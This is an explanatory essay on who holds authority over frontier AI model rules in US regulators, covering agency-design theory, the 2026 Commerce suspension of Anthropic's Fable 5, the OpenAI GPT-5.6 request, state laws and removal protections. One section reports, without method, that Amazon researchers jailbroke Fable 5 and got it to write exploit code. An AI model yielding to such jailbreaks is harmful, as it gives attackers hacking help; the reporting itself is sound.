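# Who should hold authority over frontier model rules inside an AI regulator

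## What does it mean to hold authority over frontier model rules?

Authority over frontier model rules is the power to decide which of the most capable general-purpose AI systems the law covers, what their developers must do, and what happens when a developer doesn't comply. A legislature can give all of this power to one official or divide it among many, and the people who exercise it in practice are often not those named in the statute.

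*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals by December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. Within the department, authority over the rules could rest with the cabinet secretary, the regulator's own director, the engineers who run the tests, or the lawyers who would have to defend a ban in court.

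Huq (2026), in *Regulatory Design Choices for AI*, separates what a law targets (computing power, data or models) from who regulates and from the legal form of the rules. On who regulates, Huq discusses how a national regulator can pass tasks down to regional governments or up to an international body. A further choice is who holds authority inside the regulator. Magill and Vermeule (2011), in *Allocating Power Within Agencies*, describe agencies as "a 'They,' not an 'It'". Political appointees, civil servants, scientists and lawyers work in the same agency and regularly disagree about what it should do.

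### What counts as a frontier model

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. Legislators have set fixed thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the European threshold but below both American ones.

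Computing power is a rough stand-in for danger. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential proposal, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they wanted have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and they offered a very large amount of training computation as a first filter. Because developers can also reach the same performance with better data or algorithms, as they warned, somebody has to keep revising the threshold.

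The threshold for coverage can depend on the developer as well as the model. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills in Congress, would vary its requirements with the size of the developer. Whoever has the authority to adjust either kind of threshold can bring a company under the rules, or exempt it, without changing any safety requirement.

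### The decisions and their possible holders

Coverage is one of six decisions that any set of frontier model rules requires, and a legislature could assign each to a different person or body.

| Decision | What it settles | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which models or developers the rules reach, and when the threshold moves | Legislature, political head, board, technical staff |
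| Safety standard | How much risk is too much, and which safeguards are enough | Political head, board, technical staff, industry-funded body |
| Testing | Who examines a model, by what methods and with how much access | Technical staff, independent verifier, the developer itself |
| Release | Who permits a launch, delays it or withdraws a model | Political head, board, a named official lower down, a court |
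| Penalty | Whether to act on a breach, and how severely | Agency lawyers, prosecutors, board, courts |
| Appeal | Who can overturn any of the above | Adjudicator within the agency, board, courts |

A political head is a minister, secretary or agency chief whom elected leaders choose and who answers to them. A board gives the same powers to several members, who have to vote. Technical staff test models and draft rules, and they normally stay when governments change. Agency lawyers and public prosecutors decide which cases the government brings, and judges rule on them. Outside bodies can also do some of the work. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would make frontier developers submit to review by independent verification organizations, private bodies that check developers' safety measures.

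Even a routine decision involves several people. Magill and Vermeule describe the US Food and Drug Administration seizing an adulterated drug. A front-line agent gathers the facts and carries out the seizure. Supervisors may have written the manual that the agent followed, and an agency attorney advises on the case and then defends it. If the government loses, lawyers, civil servants and appointees help decide whether to appeal.

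Congress sometimes names the official who must decide. When the same agency wants to detain food in an emergency without going to a judge, the statute requires approval from the department's secretary or a designated official who ranks no lower than district director. At the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, the general counsel, not the board, has the final say on whether to issue a complaint. A drafter of frontier model rules could be just as precise about who has the power to stop a model, and could place that power at any level of the agency.

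### Formal and effective authority

The official who signs a rule may not be the person who actually decides what it says. The standard account of this gap comes from economics. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority, and actual control over a decision real, or effective, authority. They observe that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. They explain this by differences in information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate, but has little reason to when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

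In their model, a principal and an agent must pick one of several projects or none. The projects all look alike beforehand, and at least one is so bad that an uninformed person would rather pick none than choose at random. In an AI regulator, the principal is the head, the agent is the technical staff, and a project is a ruling on an AI model, such as approving it with certain safeguards or restricting who may use it. By studying a case, the head learns the consequences of every option with probability E, and the staff learn them with probability e. Studying takes effort, and neither can be certain of learning the consequences.

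Each side has a favourite ruling, worth B to the head and b to the staff. Two numbers between zero and one measure how far their interests match: α is the share of B that the head can expect from the staff's favourite, and β is the share of b that the staff can expect from the head's. When the head holds formal authority, the payoffs are:

head: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cost of the head's effort

staff: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − cost of the staff's effort

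An informed head picks their own favourite, whatever the staff recommend. If only the staff are informed, they propose their favourite and the head signs, because even a modest share of B is better than nothing. If neither is informed, the regulator issues no ruling.

As an invented example, suppose 100 cases arrive and the organisation chart shows the head deciding all of them. The head knows enough to judge 20 of them (E = 0.2) and decides those independently. The staff know enough to judge 70% of the other 80 (e = 0.7), so they in effect decide 56. In the remaining 24, nobody knows enough to judge.

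Suppose the legislature gives formal authority to the staff, and everyone works as hard as before. The staff decide 70 cases, and the head's advice settles the six in which only the head is informed. Neither side is informed in the other 24. Control shifts only in the 14 cases in which both sides are informed (0.2 × 0.7). If the two sides want the same ruling in half of those, the reform changes seven outcomes in a hundred, a small effect for a change that might take years to pass.

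Aghion and Tirole show that staff with formal authority study their cases harder, because nobody can overrule them, while the head studies less. This gain in initiative is their main argument for delegation, and the drawback is that the head loses control.

### What happens when nobody decides

When no official acts, a default rule, usually in the statute, determines what happens to a model. An AI regulator therefore lacks the neutral option that Aghion and Tirole assume, in which doing nothing is worth zero to everyone. If developers may launch unless somebody objects, the 24 unjudged models reach the public without anyone in government having understood them. If developers need approval first, all 24 wait, including any harmless ones. Of the three proposals in Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, according to Hashim and colleagues.

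The default also determines who has to persuade the head to act. If the default is "release", staff who want to stop a model need the head's signature, and a head who wants to avoid a dispute can simply leave the file unread. If the default is "no release", the model stays off the market until the head signs, so the developer has to press for a decision.

The US Supreme Court dealt with strategic inaction in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles without deciding whether they endangered public health. It argued in part that the president and Congress were still working on a broader approach. The Court held that only reasons the statute made relevant could justify the refusal. Magill and Vermeule do not claim that the agency's scientists will always win, but they think the ruling strengthened them against its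 political appointees, who could no longer leave emissions unregulated without addressing the evidence.

The same official has less power if they can only stop a model after launch than if they can withhold approval beforehand. Aghion and Tirole analyse the power to stop a project later as contingent delegation, in which the agent starts without permission and the principal can halt the project only at a significant loss. The principal then steps in only when the loss from continuing exceeds the loss from reversing. Some releases cannot be reversed at all. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, copies spread, and Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, describes that spread as permanent and irrevocable.

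### When the head and the staff want different things

The staff's 56 cases depend on the head's willingness to sign. In the basic model the head is always willing, because the staff's favourite ruling cannot hurt the head. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote, noting that if some options would do harm, an uninformed head can refuse to sign until the staff produce evidence that rules those options out.

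A small extension of their model shows roughly how much trust this takes. Suppose a good ruling brings the head a benefit B, a bad one brings a loss L, and α is now the chance that the staff's proposal is good from the head's point of view. Signing is worthwhile only if αB is greater than (1 − α)L, so α must exceed one half if L equals B, and nine tenths if L is nine times B. People fear very large losses from frontier models, so a head may need to trust the staff almost completely before signing blind. If the head lacks that trust and the staff cannot prove their point, the default governs the 56 cases as well as the 24, for a total of 80 out of 100.

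Divergence does damage well before that stage. The head's return on a little more study is (1 − αe)B, and with e at 0.7 it rises from 0.37B when α is 0.9 to 0.79B when α is 0.3. A suspicious head therefore checks more, and staff who see more of their proposals overturned put less effort into the next one. They also share less of what they already know, because in the model they gain from sharing it only when β is greater than e. With e at 0.7, staff who expect less than 70% of their preferred benefit from the head's choice do better to keep it to themselves.

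Effective authority can shift even when interests and laws don't change. A head with too many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and a head with little time signs after a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole add that staff who answer to several superiors may be able to play them off against each other, though rival superiors may also veto more.

Magill and Vermeule come close to the opposite conclusion about urgency. American judges review agency decisions less strictly in emergencies. In 2004, for instance, a federal appeals court upheld emergency rules under which aviation authorities had revoked the licences of foreign pilots as security risks. Looser review makes political appointees less dependent on the scientific and legal record that their staff supply. Both accounts seem right, but for different agency heads. When time is short, a head who doesn't know whether a model is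 dangerous will rely on the staff, while one who has already decided can go ahead without them.

It is uncertain how well any of this describes real regulators. Aghion and Tirole admit that effective authority is hard to measure. Counting how often a head overrules the staff understates the head's power, because staff hold back proposals they expect the head to reject. Magill and Vermeule present their claims as hypotheses, and they found very little systematic evidence on them.

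The model also leaves out the developer, which is a serious omission for AI. According to Wallsten, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* noted that policymakers have a limited view of how risks are identified and managed in practice. If secrecy lowered e from 0.7 to 0.3 in the example, the staff would settle 24 cases and the default would settle 56.

### Statutes, regulations, standards and enforcement actions

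A statute is a law that a legislature passes and can change only by another vote. It creates the regulator, assigns formal authority and can set the default. It might, for example, require developers of frontier models to keep the risk of mass-casualty attacks low.

A regulation is a detailed, binding rule that an agency writes under a power granted by statute, using a procedure called rulemaking. It might specify which risks a developer must assess and how long before launch it must do so. Regulations bind the agency as well as the industry, since American courts hold an agency to its own rules until it properly changes them. Magill and Vermeule point out that senior officials can use this to control what their subordinates do.

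A technical standard describes how to do a task, such as testing whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Specialists usually write it, sometimes outside government. It becomes binding only when a statute, regulation or contract requires people to follow it, but a regulator that adopts one lets the people who wrote it decide much of what "safe" means.

In an enforcement action, an official applies the rules to one company by demanding documents, ordering it to withdraw a model, imposing a fine or going to court.

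Different people can control each of these. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed separate mechanisms for writing safety standards, giving regulators visibility into development, and securing compliance, with licences as one option for the last.

### Four levers

The four main ways to shift effective authority from one holder to another are appointment, removal, rulemaking and enforcement discretion. A superior who can choose and dismiss officials can bring their interests closer to his or her own and so has less need to overrule them, though the law on dismissal limits how far a president or minister can go. Rulemaking sets the options open to the regulator's head and staff, and sometimes the thresholds and defaults as well. Enforcement discretion, the freedom to decide whether and against whom to act, determines how much effect a rule has in a particular case.

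Money and expertise raise or lower E and e directly, but they are easy to take away. Wallsten notes that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute after less than two years. He proposes an independent research institution with about fourteen resident scholars, a budget of roughly $12 million a year and an endowment that its funder cannot revoke. It would study actors, incentives and institutions, and would not need access to proprietary models. Such a body could help a head understand how regulation affects companies, but the head would still depend on whoever runs the tests to know whether a particular model is safe to release.

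## Who decides about frontier models in the United States today?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so no federal official has a duty to assess a model before launch or a power designed to stop one. The executive branch has still intervened. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and White House staff then persuaded its rival OpenAI to hold back a new one. California and New York give their officials clearer powers, but mostly over what developers disclose.

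### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Executive orders instruct federal agencies and can't create new duties for private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power. According to S&P Global (2026), this order directs agencies to build a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before public release. Developers and officials could also agree on "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

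The administration disagreed internally about how restrictive to be, which delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios reporting relayed in Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. The less restrictive side seems to have prevailed in the order's text, which promises that the voluntary process won't become a de facto "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. On 26 June OpenAI executives said that the framework still didn't exist, so developers had no procedure to follow when the two interventions came.

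### What CAISI can and cannot require

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency, and began as the AI Safety Institute. Developers give it access by agreement. CAISI can't demand a model, make its tests a condition of launch, or order a company to fix problems found in testing. Only Congress could give it those powers. Several bills would establish CAISI in law.

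CAISI influences decisions through other officials. A secretary who wants to act against a model needs to know what the model can do, and CAISI has staff who can find out. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, CAISI raises the chance that the government knows the consequences of a ruling. But it has no formal authority, and its superiors can decide without consulting it.

The centre has little protection from those superiors. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that it has been renamed for the second time and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name matches Trump's preferred vocabulary. On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in documents that no statute governs, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates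 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

WilmerHale also mentions recent changes in the centre's leadership and staffing. It expects the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, to ask how those changes have affected the centre's capacity and independence. The secretary has less reason to defer to the centre on frontier models if it has fewer testers.

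### How the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block requests for hacking help. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable launch several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

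Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject, and that they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Axios adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

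On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Amodei refused to act and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls (Fortune, 2026).

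Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export (a "deemed export"). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and many of its own engineers are foreign, so it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. The licence requirement therefore had the effect of a recall, which Commerce had no legal power to order.

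### The legal power behind the letter

The document was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce doesn't publish these letters. It has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being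 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used the 2018 power before. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience.

This procedure concentrates authority in one office. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter needs no formal sign-off from them. S&P Global reports that this particular letter had no interagency review.

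The legal grounds look weak in at least one respect. People use Fable 5 over the internet while the model stays on servers. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Kessler's bureau concluded that remote access to software isn't an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on the bureau's website. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that Commerce doesn't already have that power.

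The second ground has a narrower problem. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but a regulation tied to particular countries had never been used to require a licence for every foreigner. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised a free speech question, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected expression.

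One customer, the US company Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to Mayer Brown, Legion has employees in Canada and claims the government exceeded its statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the filing, which makes a ruling on the central question harder to obtain. A secretary who can impose an order overnight and lift it within weeks may rarely have to defend it in court.

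### Who took the decision

Lutnick signed, so he held formal authority, but several people took part in the decision. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, relays a Politico account of tense calls Amodei had with Lutnick, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others. Bessent reportedly told Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. If the *Post*'s report is right, Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak was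 mostly an occasion to impose controls that part of the government already wanted.

The technical staff's contribution is much less clear. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that another part of Commerce handled that function and named CAISI. Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers tested both the company's original and its improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

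These accounts can be reconciled. Testers might find the safeguards strong by industry standards while a secretary judges them too weak for a model this capable, and no law specified how strong they had to be. But the account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in presenting that view favourably. Either way, Lutnick didn't need CAISI's agreement to act.

The dispute over the evidence shows why such agreement would have been useful. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the software flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed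 far out of proportion to the report's contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it fixed the problem.

That reply doesn't address the technical point. If cheaper models give an attacker the same help, withdrawing Fable 5 removes very little risk. The administration may have worried more that a better jailbreak would unlock the model's full abilities, which were behind the same safeguards. That concern would be reasonable, but it would apply to any highly capable model, because Anthropic and many security experts think nobody can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak.

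### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials and Cairncross the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Meanwhile, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, raised questions with Lutnick about the wider effects of using export law this way.

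The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his export bureau's evaluation of the risks they now presented. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces his wording. The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

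In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign its own engineers to work with the evaluators, and supply computing power for their tests.

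Those promises went well beyond fixing one jailbreak. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic had cooperated with federal testers for nearly two years, so it may have offered much of this willingly, but it was also negotiating while its best products were off the market. Ten days after Trump promised not to create a licensing regime, Commerce had required a licence. By the end of the month, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

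### The request to OpenAI

In late June, two White House offices, Cairncross's cybersecurity office and the one that handles science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. They did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. According to Business Standard, Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve it before a wider launch.

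OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced a limited release. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Altman wrote publicly that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). In early July, the German broadcaster DW relayed an Axios report that the White House had cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. OpenAI set the full launch for 9 July.

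The request worked partly because of what had just happened to Anthropic. "Companies will not screw with the White House", one person told Axios after the Fable order, calling the result a de facto licensing regime. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers didn't follow the path set out in the June order, although the order's text contains no such sanction.

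Officials also decided which models this applied to. An administration official told Axios that other existing models weren't national security threats because they didn't exceed the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The government chose this threshold without setting a computing limit, publishing a test or holding a vote. Developers can't easily tell in advance whether officials will consider a model equal to Mythos, whereas they can measure how much computation they have used.

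Developers also could not tell which official to ask. Gold reports that AI companies were confused because Commerce had acted against Anthropic while the White House had approached OpenAI. The president's allies were divided too. Sacks defended the Fable order in mid-June, but by the end of the month he was warning that limits on access endangered Trump's pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

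Speed is the best argument for what the administration did. About a day passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown, and no rulemaking or multi-member vote could have moved that fast. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, a slower process would have left it open to attackers. The drawback is that nobody had to state a standard beforehand, so Anthropic couldn't have known what it had to meet, and Congress had no standard for judging Lutnick's decision.

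### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord gives no official the power to respond if a company ignores its auditor, and it leaves most of the authority with the companies' own boards.

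Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

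The force has two main jobs. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the first as outreach to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The second is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of the federal government. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* gives a deadline of 120 days, which is about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement on 4 October. STL.News adds that the force will examine how companies report AI-related breaches and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its "existing authorities".

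Trump announced the task force in a social media post, and a president can't give a task force new powers over private companies. Its members keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's agency, for example, can investigate companies and has opened an inquiry into AI developers. Clayton's position as head of the task force doesn't let him suspend a model. He would have to persuade someone with a statutory power, and the four members named in October don't include Lutnick, who used such a power in June.

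Clayton could still have considerable authority in practice. He reports directly to the president and can bring together agencies that acted separately in June, so developers might at least know whom to contact. The arrangement also puts the head of the intelligence agencies closer to release decisions than CAISI's engineers are.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) have written frontier model legislation. The California and New York laws both rely on disclosure, and neither lets an official approve a model before launch. They differ in who can add detail to the rules.

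| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
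| Who can develop the rules | Mainly the legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | The office, by regulation |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. California sets no test that a model has to pass, so in effect the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The Attorney General can sue if the developer breaks its published commitments.

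California splits the remaining work among agencies with little power over one another. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports of serious incidents, and developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office can't fine anyone, and it can write regulations only to accept federal incident reporting as a substitute for the state's. From 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to the law's definitions, including the definition of a frontier model. Legislators can ignore these recommendations, so elected politicians still decide which models the law covers.

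New York gives a state agency more authority than California does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended law creates a frontier AI office inside the state's financial regulator, and that office can write regulations as well as receive reports. Specialist staff could therefore shape what developers have to disclose without a new statute.

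In both states, different officials hold the information and the power to punish. The governor appoints the heads of the agencies that receive the reports, but voters elect the Attorney General, who may belong to a rival faction or be planning to run for governor. An Attorney General can bring a case that the governor would prefer to avoid, but depends partly on the governor's appointees to learn that something went wrong.

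The penalties are small for companies of this size. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, according to Herrera and Nolan, so a $1 million fine would be about a millionth of its value. State officials probably have more influence through publicity and court-ordered disclosure than through fines. Lutnick's letter deprived Anthropic of its best products for more than two weeks, and no state official has a comparable power under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

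### Federal attempts to displace state law

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws as a group. In December 2025 the president signed an order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list.

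The order didn't repeal any state laws. Overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, generally takes an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, and a court decides whether the two conflict. The task force can choose which state to sue, but California's law stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

Congress now looks less likely to override state law completely. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act to preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

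## Whom do a regulator's leaders answer to?

The bills before Congress would give a federal regulator powers over frontier models that CAISI lacks. The regulator's leaders would have reason to please whoever can appoint and dismiss them, even if that person never gives them instructions. For more than a century, Congress limited the president's control over some regulators by restricting the dismissal of their leaders. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that practice for nearly every agency that enforces rules against companies.

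### How appointment and removal divide power

The US Constitution sorts federal officials by rank. The president nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. Inferior officers work under principal officers, and Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint them without a Senate vote. Ordinary employees, including engineers who test models and report the results, have no significant legal power and get their jobs through normal hiring.

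| Device | How it works | Whom it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Choice by the president | The president picks the leader, usually someone with similar aims | President |
| Choice by a department head | A secretary appoints an official without a Senate vote | Secretary, and the president who can dismiss the secretary |
| Senate confirmation | A majority of senators must approve the nominee | Senators, but only until the vote |
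| Fixed term | The appointment runs out after a set number of years | The official, if the law also restricts dismissal |
| Staggered terms | Seats on a board fall vacant in different years | Earlier presidents, whose appointees stay on |
| Party-balance rule | No party may hold more than a bare majority of seats | The party out of power |
| For-cause protection | The president may dismiss an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty | The official |
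| Acting official | Someone fills a vacant post temporarily | President |

Staggered terms lengthen the time a new president needs to appoint a majority of a board. On a five-member board with seven-year terms, a seat falls vacant about every 17 months, so a president relying only on expiring terms would need a full four-year term to appoint three members. For-cause protection maintains this schedule by preventing the president from removing members early without cause. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, defines an agency as independent when a statute limits the president's ability to remove its principal officers for political reasons.

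A president can use acting officials to avoid Senate confirmation for a while. When a Senate-confirmed post falls vacant, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 normally puts the first assistant in charge, but the president may instead choose a confirmed official from elsewhere in government or a senior employee of the same agency. An acting official can usually serve for 210 days, or longer while a nomination is pending. If an AI regulator had a single head, a president could therefore have someone the Senate had not confirmed for that job run it for many months. The Act excludes members of independent boards, so their seats stay empty until the Senate acts. If enough seats are empty, the board may lack a quorum to vote.

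### The dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission

Congress gave the FTC nearly all of these devices. The agency has five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes how the Federal Trade Commission's membership changed in 2025. Democrats held three of the five seats that January. On his first day in office, Trump made Andrew Ferguson chair, as the law allowed. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, leaving two commissioners from each party while Trump's nominee for her seat waited for Senate confirmation. In March Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued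 service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct.

Confirming Trump's nominee would have given Republicans three of the FTC's five seats, so he didn't need the dismissals to win a lasting majority. The dismissals gave him immediate control and left nobody from the other party on the commission to object from the inside. When the Court ruled more than a year later, the FTC still had only two members.

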